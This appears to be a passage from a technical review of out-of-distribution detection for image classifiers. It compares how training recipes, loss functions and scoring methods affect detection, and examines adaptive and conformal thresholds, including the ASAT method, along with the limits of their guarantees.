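| CutMix (patches from other images) | 78.6% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 (improved recipe) | 80.9% | 63% |
| Strong adversarial training | 54.6% | 73% |

Earlier studies had suggested that a more accurate classifier also detects OOD images better. Krumpl and colleagues found that this held only up to the accuracy of the original recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point, mainly because of the adversarially trained networks, and −0.08 above it.

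They describe the whole pattern as a rise followed by a fall, but above the original recipe's accuracy the correlation is only −0.08, so accuracy alone is almost no guide to detection. The recipe matters more than the accuracy it produces. Two of the improved recipes reached about 80% accuracy, but one had an average FPR95 of 48% and the other 69%.

The poor average for supervised contrastive training covers 21 methods, many of which depend on outputs or on particular activations. Training that arranges features well for one distance can weaken other scores, so the average does not contradict Sun and colleagues, who found that contrastive training improved nearest-neighbour detection on ImageNet.

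### How much depends on the combination?

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among the network, the method and the group of OOD images. The group of OOD images accounted for 34%, and the choice of method, averaged over all networks and OOD groups, for only 7%.

Another 21% came from the interaction between network and method, which is how much one method's advantage over another changes from network to network. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, on which most methods struggled, this share rose to 33%.

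They also ranked the methods on each network by average AUROC. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.2 out of 21, and ASH was also near the top. The maximum softmax probability ranked among the lower methods. However, SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or close to their best on the original recipe, the network that developers of new methods usually test on, and could be mediocre on others.

Two other methods were more stable. GRAM compares correlations between activations in several layers with those seen in training, and fDBD measures how far a feature is from the boundaries between classes. Their AUROC averaged only about two points lower on the various networks than on the original one. GRAM, which dates from 2020, had a mean rank of 6.5.

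### What training changes inside the network

Krumpl and colleagues inspected features and logits to explain the losses. Strong regularisation compressed the features, set more of their values close to zero and narrowed the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD images overlapped more. They saw this in networks trained with CutMix, the TorchVision 2 recipe or MixUp, which blends two images and their labels.

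The training target can limit the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. The usual target gives the correct class a probability of 1, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, might instead set target probabilities of 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the other 999 classes. The loss is then lowest when the gap is $\ln(0.9001/0.0001)$, or about 9.1, and any larger gap increases it. As a result, very familiar images can no longer stand out by having much higher logits than other images.

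Scores that rely on high logits or a few large activations lose their signal when training changes these quantities. Distances and correlations depend less on absolute size. This explanation fits the results, but it comes from comparing finished networks whose training recipes differ in several ways at once, so it cannot establish which change in the features caused which drop in separation.

For networks with standard training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top-ranked methods from published benchmarks. For networks with strong regularisation or other advanced training, they recommend using methods such as the nearest-neighbour distance, the relative Mahalanobis score or GRAM, or testing methods on the network in question. Their main results cover only the ResNet-50, but a smaller experiment with vision transformers supported them.

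### Does another loss function help?

Genç and colleagues instead varied the loss function and used a ResNet-18 throughout. They trained five networks for each of four losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

- Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers.
- Prototype loss pulls each feature towards a learned centre for its class.
- Triplet loss requires images of the same class to be closer together than images of different classes, by a fixed margin.
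- Average-precision loss rewards the network for ranking images of a class above all others.

The table gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |
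| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |

On CIFAR-10, triplet and average-precision losses had a small lead. With more classes, cross-entropy was generally as good or better, and on ImageNet-200 it led on both kinds of OOD image. Triplet loss also had a classification accuracy of only 68% there, compared with 87% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets become harder to form when there are many varied classes, but they did not test this.

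The experiment changed the score along with the loss, so we cannot separate their effects. The triplet networks used the distance to the single nearest training feature, and the others used the maximum softmax probability or entropy. We cannot tell how a nearest-neighbour distance would have performed on the cross-entropy networks. However, the triplet networks also used that nearest neighbour to classify each image, so their low accuracy on ImageNet-200 suggests that their features were worse.

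In these results too, higher accuracy did not always mean better detection. On CIFAR-100, prototype loss had the highest accuracy, 78.2% compared with 77.1% for cross-entropy, but a lower AUROC on both kinds of OOD image.

### Should mislabelled images count as familiar?

The standard tests reward a score for accepting every ID image, including those the classifier labels wrongly. A person relying on the system may object that a wrong label does the same harm whatever caused it. On this view, a good score should accept correctly labelled ID images and reject everything else.

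Krumpl and colleagues measured the quantities needed to compare the two views. The table gives the AUROC of three scores across their networks for each pair of groups. Ideally, the first group in each pair ranks higher.

| Score | Correct ID vs. OOD | Mislabelled ID vs. OOD | Correct ID vs. mislabelled ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
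| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The standard AUROC is an average of the first two columns, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. At 76% accuracy, it is about 85% for the maximum softmax probability, 88% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 90% for GRAM.

If mislabelled images should be rejected, the first and third columns matter instead. If half of the images to reject are OOD and half are mislabelled ID images, the AUROC is about 88% for the maximum softmax probability, 76% for the nearest-neighbour distance and 70% for GRAM, which is the opposite order. The maximum softmax probability leads for any mixture of the two because it is ahead in both columns. Standard comparisons therefore rank it low partly because they penalise it for rejecting images that the classifier got wrong.

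One argument for the standard test is that the two kinds of error need different remedies. An expert can correct the label of a known disease, but an unknown disease may require a new class and new training data. A system that must recognise new classes needs a score that detects them, and GRAM's results show that such a score need not respond to mislabelling at all. Paplhám and colleagues found a weak correlation between the rankings for OOD images and for avoidable errors, which also suggests using two separate scores.

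### Do these scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that these scores don't measure whether an image comes from another distribution. Scores computed from the outputs measure whether the classifier is uncertain about which known class to choose, and scores computed from the feature measure whether that feature is unusual. A difficult photograph of a known class can make the classifier uncertain, and an unknown object can produce an ordinary feature and a confident label.

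The maximum softmax probability supports the first part of this argument. It separates correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of 85%, but it separates mislabelled ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of only 68%. Much of what it measures is therefore how hard the image is for the classifier.

GRAM is a partial counterexample, since it separates OOD images about equally well from correctly and incorrectly labelled ones. However, the average includes digits and synthetic images, which differ from photographs in simple visual patterns. A score that uses early layers can detect these patterns without detecting that the object is new. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that early layers helped with far-OOD images but made near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100 worse, which is a reason for caution about GRAM's result.

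A score can be useful without directly measuring the right quantity if it is usually higher for ID images, but how useful it is depends on the OOD images. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, AdaSCALE accepts only 8% of iNaturalist plants at a TPR of 95%. On NINCO, the lowest FPR95 that Pasarkar and Dieng report for any of their twelve scores on any of the three ImageNet networks is 42%. People had checked NINCO's images for ID objects, so contamination can hardly explain that figure. The objection that scores don't directly measure the right quantity therefore remains strong for unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones.

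### The true positive rate at a 5% limit

Genç and colleagues report only AUROC. Pasarkar and Dieng also report FPR95, as do Krumpl and colleagues, but neither measure determines the TPR at an FPR of 5%.

The published figures give an upper bound on the TPR at the 5% FPR limit. In Pasarkar and Dieng's ImageNet results, the lowest FPR95 on any single OOD set is 6.9%, for the Vendi Novelty Score on iNaturalist with the ResNet-50. Since this is above 5%, all twelve scores have an achievable TPR below 95% at the limit, on every network and OOD set. The results don't show how far below 95% it is.

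It can also be impossible to tell which of two scores is better at that limit. On NINCO with Swin-T, the nearest-neighbour distance has a lower FPR95 than the maximum softmax probability (59% compared with 61%), but its AUROC is 4.5 points lower. The part of the ROC curve above a TPR of 95% can account for at most about two of those points, so the maximum softmax probability must have the higher TPR at some FPR below 59%. The figures don't show whether it does at 5%. Researchers could find out without running the networks again, because the image scores they use to compute FPR95 also give the TPR at any other limit.

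## What does an adaptive threshold gain, and what does it inherit from the score?

An adaptive threshold uses expert labels collected during deployment to keep the FPR within a chosen limit, which a threshold set on ID images alone cannot do. It doesn't change how the score ranks the images, so it cannot raise the TPR above what the score allows.

In the simulation described earlier, with mean scores of 5.5 for ID inputs and −6 for OOD inputs, the usual threshold at 95% TPR gives an FPR of 11%. The best threshold that keeps the FPR within 5% lowers the TPR to 89%. That threshold is hard to find without knowing the OOD distribution.

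### From expert labels to a threshold

The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues repeats five steps for every input that arrives.

1. Compute the score and compare it with the current threshold. At the start, the threshold is higher than any score, so the system rejects everything.
2. If the system rejects the input, an expert labels it as ID or OOD. If the system accepts it, an expert checks it with probability $p$, which was 0.2 in the experiments.
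3. Use the OOD inputs labelled so far to estimate the FPR at every candidate threshold.
4. Add a margin for error to each estimate.
5. Move to the lowest candidate threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. If there is none, keep rejecting everything.

Without the random checks in step 2, every newly labelled OOD input would have a score below the current threshold. The estimated FPR at that threshold would fall towards zero as labels accumulated, and the algorithm would lower the threshold too far.

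Experts see every rejected OOD input but only a share $p$ of the accepted ones, so the estimate has to correct for those they miss. It counts an OOD input once if the system rejected it on arrival, and $1/p$ times if the system accepted it and an expert checked it. An accepted OOD input therefore counts $p \times 1/p = 1$ time on average, which makes the estimate unbiased.

Suppose 1,000 OOD inputs have arrived and 50 scored above the threshold. With $p = 0.2$, experts have labelled the 950 rejected inputs and about 10 of the 50 accepted ones. Counting each of those 10 five times restores the total of 50 and gives an estimated FPR of 50/1,000, or 5%.

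The operator doesn't know that 1,000 OOD inputs have arrived, because 40 of them have no label. Dividing by the 960 labelled ones would give 5.2%, a small error on the safe side. Yamada and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights instead, which is 950 + 50 = 1,000 in this example.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few checked inputs represent many unchecked ones. With 1,000 OOD inputs and a true FPR of 5%, checking a fifth of the accepted inputs instead of all of them raises the standard error from 0.7 to about 1.6 percentage points.

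### The margin and its guarantee

An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow here for two reasons. The algorithm checks the estimate after every arrival, so it has many opportunities to act on one that is wrong by chance. Earlier thresholds, which were based on earlier data, also affect which inputs are labelled, so the labelled inputs are not an independent sample.

Vishwakarma and colleagues get around the dependence by showing that the accumulated estimation error is a martingale, a sequence whose next change is zero on average whatever happened before. The law of the iterated logarithm limits how far such a sequence can stray over its entire course. The resulting margin is

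$$\psi_t = \sqrt{\frac{3c_t}{N_t}\left[2\log\log\left(\frac{3c_tN_t}{2}\right)+\log\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c_t = 1-\beta_t+\frac{\beta_t}{p^2}.$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of OOD inputs so far, $L$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor $c_t$ widens the margin to allow for the random checks, and $\beta_t$ is the share of OOD inputs whose labels came from those checks. Until the system accepts its first input, $c_t$ equals 1.

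Under the theorem, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that the true FPR stays within the limit at all times after an initial period. The experiments use $\delta = 0.2$, so the theorem allows up to one deployment in five to break the limit at some point after that period.

For $\delta = 0.2$, the initial period ends when experts have labelled about 640 OOD inputs. The guarantee does not cover this period, but this is harmless at a 5% limit because the proven margin is still far too wide at the end of the period for the system to accept anything.

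The theorem assumes that inputs arrive independently, that the ID and OOD distributions and the share of OOD inputs stay fixed, and that the scores have no heavy tails. It also assumes that the expert's labels are correct. Yamada and colleagues list noisy labels as an open problem.

If experts mistake 1% of ID inputs for OOD ones in a stream where 20% of inputs are OOD, about 4% of the inputs they label OOD are actually ID, and most of these have high scores. This has the same effect as a contaminated OOD test set. In the simulation, these labelling errors lower the highest TPR under a 5% limit from 89% to about 80%. If only 2.5% of inputs are OOD, the same error rate lowers the highest TPR to about 18%.

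Labelling an ID input as OOD wastes the experts' time but keeps the true FPR below the limit. Labelling an OOD input as ID removes that input from the FPR estimate, which does little harm if it happens at random. But if experts mainly mislabel OOD inputs that resemble known classes, which also tend to have high scores, the estimate will be too low and the system may exceed the limit unnoticed.

### Conformal thresholds protect the other rate

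Conformal methods also promise a controlled error rate without assumptions about the score, but they calibrate on ID images. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the standard procedure. Given $n$ held-out ID images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a new image receives the p-value

$$u(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s(x_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

written here for a score that is higher for ID images. The system rejects the image if $u(x)$ is at most 5%. With 1,000 held-out images, this means rejecting an image if at most 49 of them score as low as it does, which is the usual threshold for a TPR of 95%.

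A new ID image is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of rejection. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new image and the held-out ID images could swap places without changing the probabilities. Video frames usually violate this condition because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

The basic guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out images, and an unlucky set can give a higher rejection rate. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) therefore sets a minimum size for the held-out set, so that the limit holds with high probability for the particular set in use. Novello and colleagues apply a similar correction to published results. With the correction, they can be 99% sure that the AUROC does not rest on an underestimated rejection rate for ID images, and the AUROC falls by only about one or two points.

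None of this limits the share of OOD images accepted. Conformal papers usually treat outliers as the positives. As Vishwakarma and colleagues point out, an upper bound on the "false positive rate" in those papers is therefore a lower bound on the TPR as defined here.

Suppose the score is a random number unrelated to the image. A conformal threshold that guarantees a 95% TPR then also has a 95% FPR, and an adaptive threshold that guarantees a 5% FPR also has a 5% TPR. Both guarantees hold for any score, but neither is useful in practice when the score is uninformative. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise say that, for conformal methods, the quality of the score plays no part in the proof but determines how many anomalies the method finds.

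They also describe a procedure for operators who test many inputs at once. It saves experts' time by limiting the expected share of flagged inputs that are actually normal. With the limit set at 20% on the Shuttle dataset, 18% of the flagged inputs were normal and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. The procedure does not guarantee that detection rate on other datasets, because the rate depends on how well the score separates anomalies from normal inputs.

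### How long before the system accepts anything?

An expert has to label every input at first. The estimated FPR at the highest candidate threshold is zero, so this period ends when the margin added to that estimate has shrunk to the FPR limit.

With the proven margin, 1,000 candidate thresholds, $\delta = 0.2$ and a limit of 5%, this takes about 16,600 labelled OOD inputs. If 20% of inputs are OOD, about 83,000 inputs have to arrive first. Vishwakarma and colleagues consider the constants in this margin pessimistic and use a narrower one in all their experiments:

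$$\tilde\psi_t = 0.5\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{N_t}\left[\log\log\left(0.75\,c_tN_t\right)+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right]}.$$

This margin reaches 5% after about 333 labelled OOD inputs, or about 1,700 arrivals if 20% of them are OOD. The table shows the average wait observed over ten simulated runs at each OOD share, and the number of OOD inputs implied by that wait.

| OOD share | Arrivals until first acceptance | OOD inputs among them | Arrivals until the FPR is within 1 point of the limit |
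|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 | 93,011 |

The system needed about 354 OOD inputs in every case, slightly more than the formula implies. Experts therefore have to label more inputs when OOD inputs are rarer. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, they would have to label more than 300,000 inputs before the system could accept its first. The times in the last column varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 38,000 at an OOD share of 20%.

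The narrower margin is unproven. To choose its constants, the researchers tossed a simulated fair coin 10,000 times, repeated this 100 times, and looked for values that kept the running average from falling outside the margin 5% of the time or more. This is weaker than showing that few runs ever leave the margin, and it doesn't account for the many candidate thresholds. The system also starts to accept inputs after about 350 OOD labels, before the theorem's guarantee would begin.

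A coin toss is still a reasonable model for these experiments because its variance of 0.25 is close to the 0.2475 that one OOD input contributes to the estimate when the FPR is 5% and $p$ is 0.2. With fewer random checks, the variance would be higher and the constants might need to change. The tuned margin relies on experiments, so an operator who needs the formal guarantee should plan for the longer wait.

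### Dividing the shortfall

The TPR that an adaptive threshold reaches falls short of 100% by the sum of two losses:

$$100\% - \text{TPR}(\hat\lambda_t) = \underbrace{100\% - \text{TPR}_a}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{\text{TPR}_a - \text{TPR}(\hat\lambda_t)}_{\text{estimation}},$$

where $\text{TPR}_a$ is the achievable TPR at the limit $a$ and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the current threshold. Better estimation can reduce only the second loss.

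Yamada and colleagues measured both quantities on the simulated scores, with an OOD share of 20% and 100,000 arrivals. Their system can also learn a new score, but in this test it could only multiply the old score by one constant and add another. This leaves the ranking unchanged as long as the multiplier is positive, so the results apply to a fixed score. The last two columns of the table show the two parts of the shortfall, in percentage points.

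| FPR limit | First acceptance | Achievable TPR | TPR reached | Lost to the score | Lost to estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 71.1% | 49.6% | 28.9 | 21.5 |
| 5% | 2,534 | 89.1% | 87.4% | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 672 | 93.9% | 93.8% | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 209 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3 | 0.0 |

At a 5% limit, the score accounts for almost seven eighths of the shortfall, so even a perfect estimate of the threshold would gain less than two points. At a 1% limit, estimating the threshold accounts for nearly as much of the shortfall as the score does. The first acceptance took 26 times as long as at 5%. This is close to the expected factor of 25, since the margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. The true FPR at the end was only 0.2%, so the threshold was still much stricter than necessary.

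The wait at a 5% limit was longer than the 1,770 arrivals in the previous table because the system used a wider margin, with a leading constant of 0.65 instead of 0.5. The 2024 method would therefore lose slightly less to estimation.

The next table shows how the loss from estimation shrinks as labels accumulate in the same simulation. It applies the two margins of Vishwakarma and colleagues at a 5% limit, assuming the FPR estimates are exactly right and ignoring the small effect of the random checks on the margin.

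| Labelled OOD inputs | Tuned margin | TPR | Proven margin | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.1 points | 69% | 28 points | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 80% | 20 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 1.4 | 86% | 9.0 | 0% |
| 20,000 | 0.7 | 88% | 4.6 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 88% | 2.1 | 84% |

With the tuned margin, almost all the improvement comes from the first few thousand OOD labels. After that, only a better score can raise the TPR by more than a point or two.

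### What do the random checks cost?

A higher TPR saves expert time because experts see fewer ID inputs, but the saving is limited. In the run with a 5% FPR limit, experts labelled about 46,000 of the 100,000 inputs. Even a perfect score would have required about 36,000 labels, for all 20,000 OOD inputs and a fifth of the 80,000 ID inputs.

Yamada and colleagues also varied the share of accepted inputs that experts check.

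| Share checked | Labels in 100,000 arrivals | TPR reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36,235 | 86.8% |
| 10% | 39,257 | 87.4% |
| 20% | 46,229 | 87.4% |
| 40% | 59,535 | 87.5% |

Checking 10% instead of 20% required about 7,000 fewer labels with no visible loss in TPR, and the FPR stayed below 5% in every case. But the OOD distribution never changed in this test. If harder OOD inputs start to arrive and the system accepts them, only the random checks can detect the errors, and halving the number of checks roughly halves the rate at which they do so.

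### Six scores on CIFAR images

Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested the method with a 5% limit on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, using six scores: ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, energy, SSD, ViM and nearest-neighbour distance.

With the nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, the fixed threshold at 95% TPR gave an FPR far above the 5% limit throughout. An adaptive threshold without a margin for error also exceeded the limit. With the tuned margin, the FPR stayed within the limit, and the threshold ended up very close to the best one. A margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that is valid at one moment chosen in advance, also kept the FPR within the limit in these runs, but the threshold approached the best one more slowly.

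Yamada and colleagues' results support this. They tested energy and nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 and a mixture of near-OOD sets as the OOD images. The adaptive threshold kept the FPR below 5% in all four combinations of score and OOD set, and the fixed threshold did so in none. They give the FPR of fixed thresholds on CIFAR-10 as 32% to 91% across the OpenOOD benchmark.

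An adaptive threshold can keep the FPR low with any score. The TPR depends on how well the score separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images, which varies greatly among the six scores. Novello and colleagues report the AUROC of five of them on the benchmark's ResNet-18 networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
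| Nearest neighbour | 90.7% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| ViM | 88.5% | 93.1% | 74.8% | 82.1% |
| Energy | 86.9% | 91.7% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.7% | 90.2% | 58.8% | 70.1% |
| ODIN | 80.3% | 87.2% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

These figures give only a rough idea of the achievable TPR. If the ID and OOD scores were normal with equal spread, then at an FPR of 5% the nearest-neighbour distance could reach a TPR of about 59% on CIFAR-10 against near-OOD images, but Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 could reach only about 9%. An adaptive threshold on the Mahalanobis score would keep the FPR at 5% but still send about nine out of ten ID images to an expert.

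### When harder OOD inputs start to arrive

In a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, the OOD images came from MNIST, SVHN and Textures for the first 50,000 arrivals, and then from Tiny ImageNet, Places365 and CIFAR-100, which are harder to distinguish from the training images. The theorem does not cover such a change. More of the new OOD images score above the old threshold, so the FPR rises above 5% until the threshold adjusts.

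When Yamada and colleagues reversed the order, so that easier images replaced harder ones, the FPR did not exceed the limit. The threshold is then too strict for a while, which lowers the TPR.

Which images are harder to detect depends on the score. Energy and ODIN separate near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 slightly better than they separate far-OOD images, according to the AUROC figures above, so the same change could raise the FPR with one score and lower it with another.

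An estimate that uses all past labels adapts slowly, because it keeps averaging in OOD inputs that no longer arrive. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore use a window of only the most recent OOD labels. A smaller window drops old inputs sooner, but its size limits how narrow the margin can become.

We can quantify this trade-off with their simulation, in which the OOD mean rises from −6 to −5 after 50,000 arrivals. The table gives the results implied by the tuned margin at an OOD share of 20%, again assuming accurate estimates.

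| Window (OOD labels) | TPR before the change | FPR just after it | Arrivals until the FPR is back at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 3.6% | never above 5% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 6.1% | about 9,000 |
| 10,000 | 87% | 6.7% | about 27,000 |
| all labels | 87% | 6.7% | about 170,000 |

The smallest window never breaks the limit because its margin is wide enough to allow for this particular change. The wide margin also keeps the TPR about seven points lower while nothing changes. At a 5% limit, a system with a window of fewer than about 333 labels would never accept anything, because the margin would stay too wide. With the proven margin, the smallest usable window is about 16,600 labels, so a system with a formal guarantee between changes would also be slow to detect them.

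Vishwakarma and colleagues also tried restarting the algorithm after a change. When the estimated FPR minus the margin exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises an alarm, empties the window and rejects everything until enough new labels arrive. Both the TPR and the FPR therefore drop to zero immediately, then rise gradually. In their simulation, a window of 10,000 labels was a good compromise. With 5,000 labels, the algorithm detected the change earlier but did not get as close to the best threshold, and without a window it detected the change late.

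A restart makes sense where a wrong acceptance is dangerous and experts can handle the extra labeling. It repeats the initial wait, and if 20% of inputs are OOD, experts must label at least another 1,700 inputs.

### Why a change in ID inputs leaves the FPR alone

The best threshold depends only on the OOD scores, and the algorithm estimates the FPR from OOD inputs alone. A change in the ID inputs therefore affects only the TPR.

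Vishwakarma and colleagues lowered the mean ID score from 5.5 to 5 halfway through a run and kept the OOD mean at −5. The best threshold under a 5% limit on the false positive rate stays at about 1.6, but the achievable TPR falls from about 84% to 80%, and experts have to label more ID inputs.

By contrast, a conformal threshold set for a TPR of 95% before the change lies at about −1.1, and its TPR falls to about 94% afterwards. Its guarantee no longer holds because the new ID inputs are not exchangeable with the held-out ones. Its FPR stays at 16%.

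A change in the share of OOD inputs only alters how quickly new OOD labels arrive. But many real changes affect both ID and OOD inputs. A dirty lens blurs photographs of unknown objects as well as known ones, so the OOD scores may shift too. If they do, the threshold has to adapt as it does when new kinds of OOD input arrive.

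## Can the score itself be improved during deployment?

The labels experts provide to set the threshold also identify examples of OOD inputs. A system can use them to train a better score, which raises the TPR that a threshold can reach. ASAT, short for "adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold", does this while trying to keep the FPR within a limit. In tests on CIFAR-10, it accepted more familiar images than any threshold on the original score could within the same FPR limit. But the proof of its FPR guarantee covers a much slower variant than the one tested.

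### Training a score on expert labels

ASAT leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small two-layer network on its features:

$$s_{\text{learned}}(x) = v^\top\,\text{ReLU}(Vh),$$

where $h$ is the feature and the matrix $V$ and vector $v$ contain the new weights. Yamada and colleagues reason that the classifier has already done most of the work of describing the image, so the new layers only have to separate ID from OOD inputs. An update has four steps.

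1. Wait for enough new OOD labels. The main experiments required 100 for each of the first 20 updates, 500 for each of the next 20 and 1,000 after that.
2. Train a new score, together with a provisional threshold, on all OOD inputs labelled so far and a fixed set of ID images.
3. Discard the provisional threshold, which may break the FPR limit, and estimate a safe one with the method from the previous section.
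4. Estimate the TPR of the new score and threshold on the fixed ID images. Keep them only if this TPR exceeds that of the old pair by a set margin.

With 10,000 ID images and a failure probability of 0.2, the margin in step 4 is about 3 percentage points.

Training needs a smooth objective, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every accept-or-reject decision the same. Yamada and colleagues therefore replace each decision with

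$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(s(x)-\lambda)}}.$$

An image scoring 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.993 of an acceptance, one scoring 0.02 above it as 0.73, and one scoring 0.1 below it as 0.007. Training then maximises the smoothed TPR minus 1.5 times the smoothed FPR.

This objective does not include the 5% limit. It is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1.5, which can be at quite a different FPR. If the ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the FPR at that point is about 5% when their means are three standard deviations apart and about 11% when they are two apart. In the second case, training concentrates on images near a threshold that the system cannot use, and a penalty of about 3.6 would suit the limit better. Yamada and colleagues chose 1.5 by trying various settings offline on ID and OOD data, which an operator may not be able to do before deployment.

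Another possible weakness is that ASAT uses a fixed ID set and does not use the many ID inputs that experts label during deployment. If the deployed camera differs from the one that took the training images, the network could learn to recognise the new camera instead of unfamiliar objects. It would then reject familiar objects too, while the TPR estimated on the old images stayed high. The experiments did not test this, because they took incoming ID images from the same dataset as the fixed set.

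### How much did the TPR improve?

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 5% limit on the FPR. The OOD images came from CIFAR-100 or from a mixture of CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Places365. The system used either energy or the nearest-neighbour distance as its score until the first update.

In all four combinations, ASAT kept the measured FPR below 5%. It started accepting inputs later than the fixed-score method because it uses a wider margin for error, but its TPR soon caught up and then passed the highest TPR that the fixed score allows. Yamada and colleagues report an improvement of "over 40%" in TPR when ASAT starts from the energy score.

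The paper does not specify whether the 40% gain in TPR is relative or in percentage points. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, Energy's near-OOD AUROC of 86.9% on CIFAR-10 would correspond to an achievable TPR of about 48%. A 40% relative gain would raise that to 67%, and a 40-point gain to 88%.

Yamada and colleagues also ran ASAT starting from Mahalanobis distance, ViM, ODIN, ASH and SHE, which compares a feature with stored patterns from ID images. ASAT trains its network from scratch whatever the starting score, so the starting score mainly affects the early period and which inputs experts label. The runs are therefore not independent tests of the learned score, and a large gain over a particular starting score may only mean that this score was weak.

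Further tests used CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and either CIFAR-10 or Places365 as the OOD dataset. The largest test used ImageNet-1K as ID and OpenImage-O as OOD, with features from ViT-B/16. In that test, ASAT again had a higher TPR than fixed nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores while keeping the FPR within the limit.

A score that learns from OOD images can also rely on differences between datasets that are unrelated to new objects. OpenImage-O and ImageNet come from different collections, so the network may partly learn to tell the collections apart. The results on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence that the score detects new objects, because those two datasets look very similar.

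### Why not train an ordinary classifier?

Yamada and colleagues compared ASAT with a network of the same size that they trained to classify inputs as ID or OOD with the usual cross-entropy loss. They updated this network as often as ASAT, but its FPR repeatedly exceeded the 5% limit.

The usual loss rewards correct labels overall and does not limit the false positive rate. This classifier also had no safety margin and no random checks of accepted inputs.

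The comparison shows that training a classifier does not by itself control the FPR, but ASAT's special objective may still be unnecessary. One could use the classifier's probability of "ID" as the score and apply ASAT's random checks and safe threshold to it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, that probability would rank inputs by the ratio of ID to OOD density, which is the best possible ranking. Yamada and colleagues do not report this combination, so it is unclear how much of ASAT's advantage comes from its objective and how much from its threshold.

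### Does the proof cover the tested method?

In the first version of *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak claimed the FPR guarantee for the method as tested. They also used a looser rule for keeping a new score, which added the margin to the new TPR instead of subtracting it, so a new score could replace the old one even if its estimated TPR was slightly lower. Their 2026 revision corrects this rule and limits the proof to a "calibration-safe" variant.

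The variant estimates each new score's FPR only from OOD inputs that arrive after that score is trained. Meanwhile, the old score stays in use with its own threshold. In the experiments, however, ASAT trained each score on all past OOD labels, used the same labels to set its threshold, and deployed it immediately.

Using the same labels to train the score and estimate its FPR can make the estimate too low. Training pushes the scores of known OOD inputs below the threshold, and may do so partly by fitting peculiarities of those inputs. In the extreme case, a network could memorise every labelled OOD input and accept everything else, which would give an estimated FPR of zero and a true FPR of almost 100%.

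A milder case can also break the limit. Suppose that ASAT trains a score on 2,000 OOD inputs and that, at some threshold, 1% of them pass but 7% of new OOD inputs do. After another 500 labels, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 1\% + 500 \times 7\%}{2{,}500} = 2.2\%.$$

The margin used in the experiments adds about 2.6 points, for a total of 4.8%. The system treats the threshold as safe although the true FPR is 7%. The margin allows for chance variation in the labels but not for a score that has already adapted to them.

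The experiments suggest that this bias was small. Yamada and colleagues leave open why reusing the labels works so well in practice. Their simulations on normal scores cannot explain this, because the score there had only two adjustable numbers and could hardly memorise anything. Their FPR measurements on images could also hide a modest violation. When the OOD distribution stayed fixed, they averaged over all inputs since the start, including the period when the system accepted nothing. If that period lasts 2,500 inputs, an FPR of 6.5% afterwards averages out to 4.9% over the first 10,000 inputs.

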